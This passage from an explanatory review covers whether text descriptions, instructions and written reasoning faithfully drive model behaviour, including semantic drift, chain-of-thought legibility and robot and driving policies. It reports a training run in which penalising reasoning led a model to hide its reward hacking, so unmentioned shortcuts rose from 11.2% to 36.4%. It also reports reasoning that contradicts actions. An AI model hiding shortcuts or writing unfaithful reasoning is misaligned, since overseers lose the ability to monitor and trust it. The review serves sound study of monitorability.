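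When text is only a label for a vector, it may not describe what the vector makes the model do. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained task vectors for the language model GPT-2 and translated each into text by finding the words whose own vectors were closest. They then added a term to the training objective that pulled the task vector towards a text of their choice. For almost any text, including instructions for a different task and random sentences, they found a vector that translated into nearly that exact text and still worked for the original task. Its accuracy was usually within about 2% of the best task vector's.

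So the text nearest to a vector that makes GPT-2 judge whether a review is positive can be an instruction to do something else. This result doesn't apply directly to descriptions, because GPT-2 acted on the vector's exact numbers, not on the nearest words. In a language-parameterized model, the interpreter gets only the words, so nobody can hide a different task in the difference between a vector and its nearest words. That is an advantage of text, but it doesn't settle what the interpreter will do with the words.

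### Misleading instructions

A program wrote or altered the text in the experiments above, but Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 instructions by hand for *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* They wanted to see how much the instructions' meaning mattered when a model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some instructions described this task correctly, such as one that put "Are we justified in saying" before the second sentence. Others asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news, and some included an irrelevant remark about cooking.

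After training on the same few examples, most of the models generally did as well with irrelevant instructions, and with at least some kinds of misleading ones, as with correct instructions. A person would do badly with the misleading instructions. The largest model, the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, performed about equally with correct, irrelevant and misleading instructions when given 16 examples.

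The examples could explain much of this, since a model can learn the task from them and ignore the instruction. But with no examples, T0++, a model trained to follow instructions, scored 78% both when the instruction correctly described the task and when it asked whether the text was grammatical. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that followed the second instruction would have scored 52.7%.

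There were exceptions. T0++ did better on average with correct instructions than with any other kind, and models did much worse with no instruction text between the two sentences. The answer words also mattered a lot. When Webson and Pavlick had a small model called ALBERT answer "no" if the second sentence followed from the first and "yes" if it didn't, its median accuracy after 32 examples was about 22 points lower than with the normal meanings. These models were sensitive to the meaning of some words but not to the meaning of the instruction as a whole.

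Webson and Pavlick warn that an "illusion of instruction following" can be worse than no instructions, because people will assume that the system has understood them. The same applies to learned descriptions. If a search had produced the instruction about grammar, it would have scored as well as the correct instruction, and a reader would have concluded that the model was checking grammar.

Language models have become much better at following instructions since these models were built, and the systems that solve ARC puzzles from English rules depend on that improvement. But large, recent models can still fail in the same way, and the clearest evidence comes from robots.

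### Robots that go for the wrong object

Current robot policies are probably the closest equivalent of the interpreter in the treasure hunt. They take an instruction in English and a camera image, and produce movements. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested four such policies in scenes with several objects, where the usual instruction is to pick up a particular one, such as the tomato sauce. The researchers left the scene unchanged but named another object that was visible and within reach, such as the barbecue sauce.

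| Policy | Setting | Went for the object in the instruction, % | Went for the usual object, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Each scene in these tests had six objects, so a robot choosing at random would pick the right one about 17% of the time. All four policies did worse. With the usual instructions, however, they succeeded in at least 98% of the simulated trials, so anyone who saw only those trials would have thought the robots understood English.

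The cause is probably the training data. If each scene nearly always comes with the same task, the policy can learn which actions to take from the image alone, so training does little to make it use the words. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of policy with instructions.

The policies do react to language. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with a random sentence, success fell in every set of tasks. The size of the drop depended on how much a policy could infer from the scene. In LIBERO-Goal, where the scene stays the same and only the instruction identifies the task, random sentences cut success from about 97–98% to between 4% and 12%. With random sentences on the tasks with the sauces, π0.5 still succeeded 64.9% of the time and FastWAM 87.0%.

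The models encoded which object the instruction named but usually didn't use that information to choose a target. Jiang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the internal activity of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The probe could identify the named object, such as "barbecue sauce", almost perfectly, even though the robot usually reached for something else. The researchers also found that training on the robot tasks had reorganised the network's representation of instructions, so that it depended more on the scene and less on the object. They don't claim that this caused the failures.

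Those results show why, when the words change, we need to check that the output changes in the way the new words require, not just that it changes. *LA4VLA* (2026) reports results for a policy given instructions to move in opposite directions. The policy's movements matched the stated direction 98% of the time when the image fitted the instruction, but only 35% of the time when the image suggested the opposite direction, below the 50% expected by chance.

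The effect of changing an instruction also depends on which words change. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered instructions for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 and measured how much the predicted movements got worse. Reversing a direction or deleting the instruction had a strong effect on both policies. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene, which a person would notice immediately, had comparatively little effect. π0.5 was more sensitive to changes in verbs, and GR00T N1.7 to changes in nouns. The same sentence can therefore affect two models differently, and a reader can't tell from the sentence which of its words will affect what a model does.

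Wulff and Cangelosi found the layers where the words had the most influence by copying internal activity from a run with the original instruction into a run with the altered one. This required special tools and access to the network's internals, even though the instruction was readable.

People wrote the instructions in all these robot experiments, so the results are about interpreters, not searches for descriptions. If a learner used one of these policies to search for a description in the sauce scene, "pick up the tomato sauce" and "pick up the barbecue sauce" would nearly always lead to the same behaviour and so to about the same reward. The search would therefore keep one or the other more or less at random. If it kept "barbecue sauce", a person would read a clear English sentence about the wrong object.

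The treasure hunt was less vulnerable to this because nothing on the map showed where the treasure was, so the interpreter had to use the description to find it. This suggests that training data for a faithful interpreter should often pair the same scene with different instructions, so that the interpreter can't succeed without the words. Jiang and colleagues recommend training and testing robots on such cases.

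### Rules that reveal a shortcut

A faithful description can show that the model has learned something other than what its designers intended. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to ARC's but simpler. Each puzzle tests a basic concept, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below".

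Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. As in most work on ARC, the models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, with each digit standing for a colour. The models had to produce the answer grid and state a rule in English. The researchers then sorted the rules into those that captured the intended concept, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples.

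In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. A person and Claude both described the rule that way. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This fitted the examples by coincidence but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, o3 found the cells to paint over by looking for the colour with the largest number. The numbers are only labels, so the rule would fail if someone recoloured the grid.

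The table shows the kinds of rule behind *correct* answers. The models' results come from the setting with a medium reasoning budget and access to Python.

| Who solved the puzzle | Intended rule, % | Unintended rule, % | Incorrect rule, % | Unclear or missing, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
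| People | 74.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 18.8 |

Excluding unclear and missing rules, 91.1% of people's rules were intended, 3.9% unintended and 5.0% incorrect. So o3 was about five times as likely as people to have found a correct answer through an unintended rule, though it solved slightly more puzzles (75.6% against 73%). The comparison isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and couldn't have used the numbers. Beger and colleagues accept that people might have taken some of the same shortcuts if they had been given tables of digits.

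The researchers checked whether the models followed these rules by comparing each rule with its grid, including when the grid was wrong. The two agreed in 98.1% of cases for o3, 94.5% for Gemini and 92.4% for Claude. These rates are far higher than the robots', and they make the strange rules informative. Someone who reads that o3 is comparing colour numbers learns about a weakness that the score doesn't show.

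The rules also help predict when a model will fail. We calculated from the researchers' figures that o3's grid was correct 96% of the time when it gave an intended rule, but only 55% of the time when it gave an unintended one, even though every unintended rule fitted all the examples. The figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. A person who checked the rules before relying on the answers could therefore have avoided many mistakes. If a task vector had picked up the same shortcuts, that person would have needed further tools to notice them.

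A small experiment with a later model suggests the shortcuts are real. Beger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" in place of the digits. A solver reasoning about shapes and colours should do equally well with either. But over two runs, accuracy fell from 77–81% to 63–67%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it fell from about 23% to 13–17%. Practice with the usual digits could also explain part of the drop, and the researchers call the experiment preliminary.

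Agreement between the rules and the grids does not show that the rules influenced the grids. The model produced both in one answer, after private reasoning, and both could have come from that reasoning. Nobody changed a rule and checked whether the grid changed with it. Researchers can easily run that test on a language-parameterized model, because the description is an input to the interpreter.

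The rules also varied from run to run. The researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, and the rule fell into the same group all three times in only 54–56% of cases. So a rule that o3 gives for one answer isn't a lasting record of how o3 solves that kind of puzzle. A learned description doesn't have this problem, because the system stores it and reuses it for each new input.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

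A model can also have the right rule and fail to apply it. In 2023, GPT-4 solved only 19% of ARC puzzles when it was given English rules that people had written. Beger and colleagues found a similar gap in newer models when they presented the puzzles as pictures instead of numbers. With Python, o3 found the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%. The corresponding figures were 23.5% and 5.8% for Gemini, and 14.4% and 6.9% for Claude.

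Most of the problems seem to have been visual. The models often got the grid size wrong or put an object slightly out of place, and the researchers found such errors in about half of o3's answers and more than three quarters of Gemini's. They still judged that the rules matched the grids in over 90% of cases, so they must have been checking whether the model attempted the transformation in its rule, not whether it got every cell right.

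That's a sensible way to study reasoning, but a user who relies on a description needs to know what the system will produce. An intended rule led to the correct grid 96% of the time when o3 worked from numbers, but an equally good rule did so only about 51% of the time when it worked from pictures. A reader couldn't tell from the rule's wording which of these to expect.

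## Do the words keep their meaning when the system is trained for reward?

An interpreter first learns what words mean from people's descriptions and demonstrations. But an interpreter that only imitates people can't become much better than they are, so engineers often then train it for reward. This changes the weights that connect words to actions, and after enough training "left" might make an agent go right. Researchers call it semantic drift when what a word makes the agent do moves away from the word's ordinary meaning.

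The meanings of words can drift during training because the reward depends only on results. In a game, the agent gets the same reward for winning whatever the instructor wrote to the executor. If the instructor and executor both swap the meanings of "left" and "right", the agent walks exactly where it did before.

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas worked out when words lose their meaning during training, using a game simple enough to solve on paper. They then looked for the same drift in MiniRTS, the strategy game Hu and colleagues used in their experiments.

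### A game with two buttons

The instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half of the time, and sends the message "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a red or blue button. The pair earns a reward if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

Each half has a single number to learn. Let p be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and q the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair can succeed in two ways. Either the instructor names the correct button and the executor obeys, or the instructor names the wrong one and the executor disobeys. So the probability of success is

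pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

This equals 1 when p and q are both 1, which means the pair uses the words with their ordinary English meanings. It also equals 1 when both are 0. In that case, the instructor sees a triangle and sends "push blue", and the executor pushes red. The pair still wins every round, even though every message is false.

Training changes p and q in whatever direction raises the reward. If the executor obeys more often than not, the instructor does better by naming the correct button more often, so p rises. If the executor mostly disobeys, p falls. The same reasoning applies to q. Writing t for training time, Jacob and colleagues get

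dp/dt = q − ½

dq/dt = p − ½

(They multiply the reward by one half, which affects the speed of learning but not its direction.)

Adding the two equations shows that p + q − 1 grows in proportion to itself, so it can't change sign. If p + q starts above 1, p and q both end at 1 and the words keep their meaning, but if it starts below 1, both end at 0 and the meanings swap.

An executor can therefore start with a correct understanding of English and lose it. Suppose it obeys 60% of the time after learning from people, but the instructor is still bad at the task and names the correct button only 30% of the time. The sum is 0.9. Solving the equations for the executor gives

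q = 0.5 − 0.05eᵗ + 0.15e⁻ᵗ

and the pair develops like this:

| Training time t | Instructor names the correct button (p) | Executor obeys (q) | Rounds won, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 46 |
| 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 53 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 77 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

At first the instructor improves slightly, because the executor mostly obeys. But the instructor is wrong so often that the executor gets more reward by disobeying, and it learns to disobey faster than the instructor improves. At about t = 0.55 the executor starts to disobey more often than it obeys. After that, the instructor also gets more reward by naming the wrong button, and the two quickly settle on reversed meanings.

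The success rate rises the whole time. An engineer who watched only the reward would see a training run with nothing wrong with it.

The condition also shows how much good initial training helps. If the executor obeyed 95% of the time at the start, the words would lose their meaning only if the instructor was right less than 5% of the time. In this game, at least, the words most at risk are those the executor has only partly learned.

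### One executor with two instructors

Jacob and colleagues address this by training the executor on several tasks at once, each with a different instructor. In their second task the rewards are reversed, so the executor should push blue for a triangle and red for a square.

Suppose both instructors start with the same habits. When they see a triangle, they send "push red" 30% of the time and "push blue" 70% of the time. When they see a square, the percentages are reversed. These messages are mostly wrong for the first instructor and mostly right for the second, so the executor would gain by disobeying the first and obeying the second. The two effects cancel out, so q stays at 0.6 for now.

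The instructors don't stay where they are. Since the executor obeys more often than not, each instructor earns more by naming the button that its own task rewards, and both improve. Once they have improved a little, obeying pays better overall, and q climbs to 1. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two instructors send "push red" for a triangle, the equation for the executor is

dq/dt = ½(p₁ − p₂)

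which is zero at the start for any shared value, however bad. Jacob and colleagues proved that in this setup an executor that starts above one half never drifts.

The proof assumes that the two instructors start with the same habits. Reversed meanings would still earn full reward in both tasks, so the second task doesn't reduce the incentive to adopt them. It only prevents one instructor's early mistakes from pushing the executor towards them. By the same equations, an executor at 0.6 would still drift if the first instructor started at 0.3 and the second at 0.5. The proof also doesn't cover real networks, which have to learn far more than one number.

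### How "swordman" came to mean spearman

In the MiniRTS experiment, Jacob and colleagues started with an instructor and an executor trained to imitate human players. They then trained both for reward, which was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. The instructor still chose from a fixed list of human instructions, so its messages were always proper English and only their effect could change.

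They created more tasks by changing how strong each type of unit is against the others. Each version of the game had its own instructor, and all the instructors started from the same weights and shared one executor. The table shows how often the agents beat a set of scripted opponents under the original rules.

| Training | Wins, % | Wins with three times as much training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people only | 30.3 | – |
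| Reward, original rules only | 65.7 | 86.9 |
| Reward, original rules and two other versions | 76.5 | 90.6 |

Reward training made the agents much better. But the middle column makes training on several versions look better than it is, because each version got the same number of games, so the shared executor played three times as many in total. With an equal total, the pair trained only on the original rules won 86.9% of games, against 76.5% with training on several versions.

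To test whether the executors still understood English, the researchers paired them with instructors they had never worked with. With an instructor trained only to imitate people, the executor trained on one version of the game won 48.4% of its games, and the executor trained on three versions won 60.7%. With instructors trained separately on three other versions, the three-version executor led by 13 to 16 percentage points. When the two executors had trained on the same total number of games, its lead was only 1.5 to 4.2 points across the four tests. Training on several versions does seem to help the words keep their meaning, but much of the difference comes from the extra practice.

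Win rates are an indirect measure of meaning, because an executor's skill in battle also affects them. So Jacob and colleagues gave both executors messages that asked for a particular unit, and recorded which unit they trained. For each unit name, they calculated the proportion of times the executor trained a different type, then added up these proportions across all the names. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the one trained on three. An executor that always did as the message asked would score 0. Each name can add at most 1 and the game has only a handful of unit types, so even the better executor must have trained the wrong unit quite often. The paper gives no total for the executor before reward training, so it's unclear how many of these mismatches came from drift and how many were there from the start.

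Some words drifted more than others. "Swordman" moved towards meaning spearman, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that this is because spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules. If the executor occasionally trains a spearman by mistake when asked for a swordman, it wins a little more often, and the training then makes this mistake more common. The wrong meaning therefore brings more reward than the right one, whereas in the button game the reversed meanings brought the same reward as the ordinary ones. The instructor and executor could have had the same advantage if the instructor had asked for spearmen. The reward for winning is the same either way, so nothing in the training favours the version that a person could follow.

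This case suggests that several tasks also help because a mistake that wins games under the original rules can lose them under the others. In one of the added versions, swordsmen can attack dragons but spearmen can't. If the instructor needs swordsmen to fight dragons and the executor trains spearmen, the spearmen are useless.

### Fluent English that says something else

Agents that start with no language invent codes that are unlike English. *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes a 2017 game by Kottur and colleagues in which one bot knows an object and another has to ask questions to find out two of its attributes. The codes that such bots develop don't build meanings out of parts the way natural language does, according to *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020).

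*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) shows that a system that starts out using English can lose it when trained for reward. The researchers connected two translation networks, one that turned French into English and one that turned that English into German. Both had already learned from ordinary translation examples. The researchers then trained them together on photograph captions. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second gave to the correct German sentence, with no separate reward for keeping its own output in English.

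They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a human one.

| Training | English, BLEU | German, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second network trained further | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both trained, reward for the German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both trained, with a reward for fluent English | 21.63 | 26.88 |
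| Both trained, with rewards for fluent English and for matching the photograph | 23.65 | 27.87 |

When the networks were rewarded only for the German translation, the score of the first network's English fell by more than half. One message began "a old teaching black watching on the" and then repeated "table" to the end. The second network still produced a German sentence about an older man in black, so it had learned to get "man" from a message that didn't contain the word. In another run, the first network used "punk" in 15 of the 35 cases where the human English had "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the networks had invented this meaning during training. In one of these cases, the German translation was perfect.

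An obvious remedy is to reward fluent English as well, much as BayesPrompt favours natural prompts. Lee and colleagues changed the first network's reward to

log p(German | English) + β log p(English)

The second term comes from a separate language model, and β sets its weight. It restored most of the grammar, but a sentence can be fluent and have nothing to do with the French. In the paper's illustration, the intended message is "2 elephants and 1 lion" and the network sends "democracy is a political system". Real losses were usually smaller. For example, the network described a man in a black jacket as a man in a jacket, and the German also omitted the color.

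Their third version adds a reward for how well the English matches the photograph, as scored by another network that had learned from pictures and human captions. This network is not part of the translation game, so a private meaning for "child" shared by the two translators earns no extra reward. The researchers saw no cases like "punk" in this version. Its English was slightly less fluent, as measured by a language model, than that of the version with only the fluency reward, but it was closer to what people had written.

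The table also suggests that a system can perform well without drift. Letting the English drift raised the German score only about two points over leaving the first network alone, and both versions that kept the English from drifting scored higher. This won't be true of every task. Photographs can also only preserve the meanings of words for things people can see, so they wouldn't help much with an instruction like "wait until they attack".

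### Tests with human listeners

Lee and colleagues measured drift by comparing sentences with human translations, while Lazaridou and colleagues asked people to use the messages. In their game, a speaker describes one of two similar cartoon scenes, and a listener picks the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues trained several speakers together with an artificial listener, then tested each speaker with that listener and with people, collecting 400 human choices per speaker. Guessing would be right half the time.

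| Speaker | Correct choices by its training partner, % | Correct choices by people, % |
|---|---|---|
| Invents its own code | 98 | 50 |
| Describes the picture, no reward training | 77 | 78 |
| The same, then trained for reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from its original English | 79 | 69 |
| Picks the best of 20 captions from a fixed captioning network | 83 | 86 |

The speaker that invented its own code helped its partner most, but its messages were useless to people. Reward training had a similar effect on the speaker that began with English. Its partner's accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, while people's accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. A developer who tested the speaker only with its partner would have seen the improvement and missed the decline.

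Training for reward can't change the English of the last speaker in the table, because the weights of its captioning network are fixed. The speaker samples 20 captions from that network, and a second network learns to choose among them based on how natural each caption is and how likely a listener is to pick the right scene after reading it. This is close to the search from 2017, with the captioning network as the proposal model. Of the five speakers, this was the only one that people understood significantly better than the ordinary captioner. But it depends on at least one of the 20 captions being useful.

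Lazaridou and colleagues then tested whether meanings can drift even when every sentence is true and grammatical. The speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the correct scene. When training changed only how the speaker chose, people identified the correct scene 92% of the time and the artificial partner 88%. When training could also change the networks that the speaker and its partner used to process the pictures, the partner's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

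In one case, the speaker network described one of two scenes with "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both, so people had to guess which scene was meant, but the partner network picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the two networks had given the sentence an extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or even that the picture had a certain brightness. They call this pragmatic drift, and it is the hardest kind of drift to notice because the sentence still describes the picture correctly.

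Training with a listener that can't change prevents such agreements. The researchers trained a listener on human captions, froze it, and used it to provide the reward. People's accuracy rose from 69% to 75% with the penalised speaker from the table and from 81% to 86% with another speaker that picked among captions. Their accuracy changed little with two other speakers.

### Which learned descriptions can drift

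In all these experiments, training for reward changed the network that reads the messages, or at least the network that writes them. The networks in the picture classifier and the text editor from 2017 stayed fixed during the search for a description, so any errors their interpreters make in reading English don't get worse with use.

The treasure-hunting agent differs because its policy is still trained for reward after it has chosen a description. Suppose it chose "reach cell to the left of the triangle" when the treasure was really two cells to the left. Further training would increase its reward by teaching it to walk two cells to the left in response to the same sentence, so the description would no longer match its behavior. Andreas and colleagues reported that reward rose during this stage but didn't test whether the agent still followed its description.

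Systems that learn prompts for a frozen language model are safer in the same way as the picture classifier. GEPA can end up with a strange prompt, but it can't change how the model responds to the prompt's words. If a company later trains the same model for reward, that training can change the response. This may have happened to some of Cui and colleagues' strategy instructions for mathematics, which stopped working during ordinary training.

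### Reasoning text in current language models

Training language models to write out their reasoning before they answer is now the largest experiment of this kind. The model writes this text afresh for each question rather than storing it. But the training has the same structure as the game with the buttons, because the reward usually depends only on the final answer and the same network writes and reads the text. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding correct answers isn't enough to make the reasoning verifiable.

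The drift should be slower in these models because they train first on enormous amounts of human text, which corresponds to starting with an executor that obeys nearly all the time. They also train on a great many tasks with a single vocabulary, which should slow it further and is Jacob and colleagues' remedy on a much larger scale. How far this is enough has to be measured.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade reasoning texts for legibility on a scale from 0 (gibberish, or the wrong language) to 4 (easy to follow throughout). To check the grader, they damaged good texts, for instance by encoding them, switching language every few words, or imitating the odd style that Schoen and colleagues had found in some reasoning models. The scores dropped to between 0% and 50% of the maximum, depending on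 the damage.

They then graded five models on hard problems, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, using only the cases the models had solved.

| Model | Legibility, % of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33 |

No text scored below 2. DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese, and the grader marked some texts down for repetitive reasoning, but it found no private codes. This is good evidence that training for reward hadn't made these models' reasoning unreadable. Emmons and colleagues could test only models whose raw reasoning they could access, so the result may not hold for others.

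A sentence can be legible even when its words don't have their ordinary meaning. If a model wrote "a punk is sitting on a rock" and used "punk" to mean a child, the sentence would deserve full marks for legibility, as would "push blue" from an instructor that means red. A legibility score can detect the broken grammar in Lee and colleagues' first experiment but not the invented meaning.

A paraphrasing test comes closer to checking whether the words keep their ordinary meaning. Researchers reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning, let the model continue from the new version, and see whether it solves fewer problems. If it does, the model was relying on something in the exact wording that an ordinary reader wouldn't notice. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, recommend that developers publish results from tests like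 this along with legibility scores. They found that none of the three leading American developers reports a full set of tests of whether the reasoning reflects what the model did.

Davies and Bearman's review, which covers disclosures up to October 2026, also reports some signs that reasoning has become harder to read. They cite Schoen and colleagues' finding that some leading models use words in ways that look unnatural to people. They also mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaviour by a group of AI agents printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the agents' original reasoning. They presume that OpenAI did this because readers would have struggled with the originals. If so, those readers depended on a translation, much as they would depend on a tool to interpret a task vector, though they could still check the translation against the original words.

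Google describes the reasoning of its Gemini 4 Argon model as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". The company uses a measure like Emmons and colleagues' scale, while Anthropic and OpenAI each define and measure legibility in their own way. Nobody can therefore compare the companies' figures to tell whether the language of reasoning is drifting across the industry, or how fast.

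### A penalty on the words

The problems so far have come from rewards that ignore the text, but rewards and penalties that apply to the text can also make it less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google where this happened by accident, when a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended) also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning.

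Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any product. Over the course of training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

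Anyone monitoring the model by searching for those words would have concluded that it was taking far fewer shortcuts, when it was probably taking more. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty probably caused the change in wording.

The model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, down from 88.8%. This relative drop of 28% is much smaller than the drop in hacking-related words. One possible reason is that the model had also begun to describe shortcuts in milder terms, which would be a small shift in language. But this is only a guess, because the two figures measure different things.

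Google cites this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The same concern applies to using a legibility score as a reward. Lee and colleagues rewarded fluent text, and one of the more fluent sentences that resulted left out the colour of the man's jacket. A legibility score is more useful if developers measure it without training on it, because the model then isn't rewarded for reasoning that only looks clear.

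## Does the description carry everything the decision depends on?

A description can keep its ordinary meaning and still cover only part of what a system has learned. For example, after the treasure-hunting agent had chosen a description, Andreas and colleagues kept training its policy, and what the agent learned in this stage went into its weights. A description such as "reach cell to the left of the triangle" records where this training began but none of what the agent learned from it.

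How much this matters depends on what the extra training taught. If the agent only got better at walking around water, which would help with any description, the sentence still covers everything specific to the task. But the description never changes during this stage, so the reward doesn't depend on whether the policy keeps using it, and the weights could come to produce digging in the right place regardless of the description. An engineer could check by giving the trained agent a different description, such as "reach cell below the circle". The agent would go to the circle if the extra training was general, but keep going to the triangle if the weights now specified the task.

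In other systems, the network that makes the decision also receives information that isn't in the text. A robot, for example, needs camera images, and a sentence can't capture everything in an image. Researchers can measure how much the text affects such a system's decisions by changing only the text and keeping the other inputs the same.

### Written reasoning in cars and robots

Many recent driving and robot policies generate a few sentences of reasoning before they act. This text is new each time, unlike a learned description, but developers offer it for the same purpose, to let people see why the machine does what it does.

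*More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the reasoning that driving models write affects where they drive. The models get camera images and text giving the car's speed, recent positions and destination. They write their reasoning, then plan a path for the next few seconds. The researchers trained several versions on about 50,000 real driving situations and scored their plans on a standard benchmark, both against what the human driver did and in a simulation where the car follows the plan.

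| Version of the model | Score against the human driver | Score in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Images, car data and reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| No reasoning and no images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Reasoning with a contradictory decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |
| Images and reasoning, no car data | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model drove just as well without its reasoning, and even without seeing the road. In the fourth row, the researchers replaced the decision in the reasoning with an incompatible one from another situation, and the plan hardly changed. Only removing the speed, positions and destination made the driving worse. A car usually keeps doing what it was doing for the next three seconds, so its recent path is a good guide to where it will go, and training did little to make the model use anything else.

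Song and colleagues also mirrored the car's recent path, so that a car that had been moving left appeared to have been moving right. The reasoning still supported a left turn, because the images hadn't changed, but the plan went right. The text and the plan contradicted each other in every sample the researchers checked by hand. A reader would have found the reasoning sensible and been wrong about where the car was going.

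Reasoning text sometimes affects a model's actions more than this. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied DeepThinkVLA, a policy for a simulated robot arm, in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*. They changed the names of objects in the instruction, in the reasoning, or in both, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box", and counted how often the robot still completed the original task.

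| Instruction | Reasoning | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written by the model as usual | 97.3 |
| Correct | Names the wrong objects | 76.5 |
| Names the wrong objects | Written by the model from that instruction | 11.5 |
| Names the wrong objects | Correct | 59.3 |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning, so the reasoning affects what the robot does. But it doesn't carry everything the decision depends on. If it did, the robot would have succeeded about 97% of the time in the last row, since the reasoning there was correct. Trinh and colleagues predicted a shortfall of 5 to 15 points before they ran the test, and the actual shortfall was 38 points. Part of the shortfall may come from the conflict between the two texts or from the way the researchers inserted the reasoning.

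These results come from ten tasks that share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do. On those tasks, wrong reasoning lowered performance by about 20 points. In three other sets of tasks, where the robot could infer more from the scene, it lowered performance by only 3 to 6 points. The same policy therefore relies on its text much more in some tasks than in others, and a reader can't tell from the text how heavily the policy is relying on it.

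People can use this influence to correct a robot. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Zawalski and colleagues raised a robot's success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80% by rewriting its reasoning in response to human feedback. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures the influence by cutting the reasoning short and checking how much the robot's action differs from the one it takes after the full text. The action's dependence on the reasoning was notably low when the text was removed entirely, which the paper attributes to the robot's network having started out as one that acted without reasoning.

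Checking whether the text and the action agree is a simpler test, but it doesn't show that the action depends on the text. As Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a policy can compute its path some other way and also write a matching explanation. Their strict definition requires that changing "keep the lane" to "turn right" in a car's reasoning makes the car turn right, with no other route by which the camera image could restore the old plan. A policy that meets this definition will always produce text and actions that agree.

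Researchers had a person compare two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model from Nvidia, on 200 scenes. The version that had received extra training with rewards often planned better paths even when its reasoning was no better or was worse. The researchers then trained their own model with an added reward for agreement between the scene, the reasoning and the path. It passed all the checks in 61.4% of cases, compared with 43.4% for a model they had rewarded only for an accurate path, but its path error was about 4% larger.

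Foutter and colleagues also used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 scenes. They report that their model responded properly, in both its reasoning and its path, 1.6 times as often as Alpamayo, at 7.6% compared with 4.6%, or about five scenes compared with three. That difference could easily be due to chance, and both models failed to respond properly to nearly all the hazards.

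### When accurate predictions show that the text is complete

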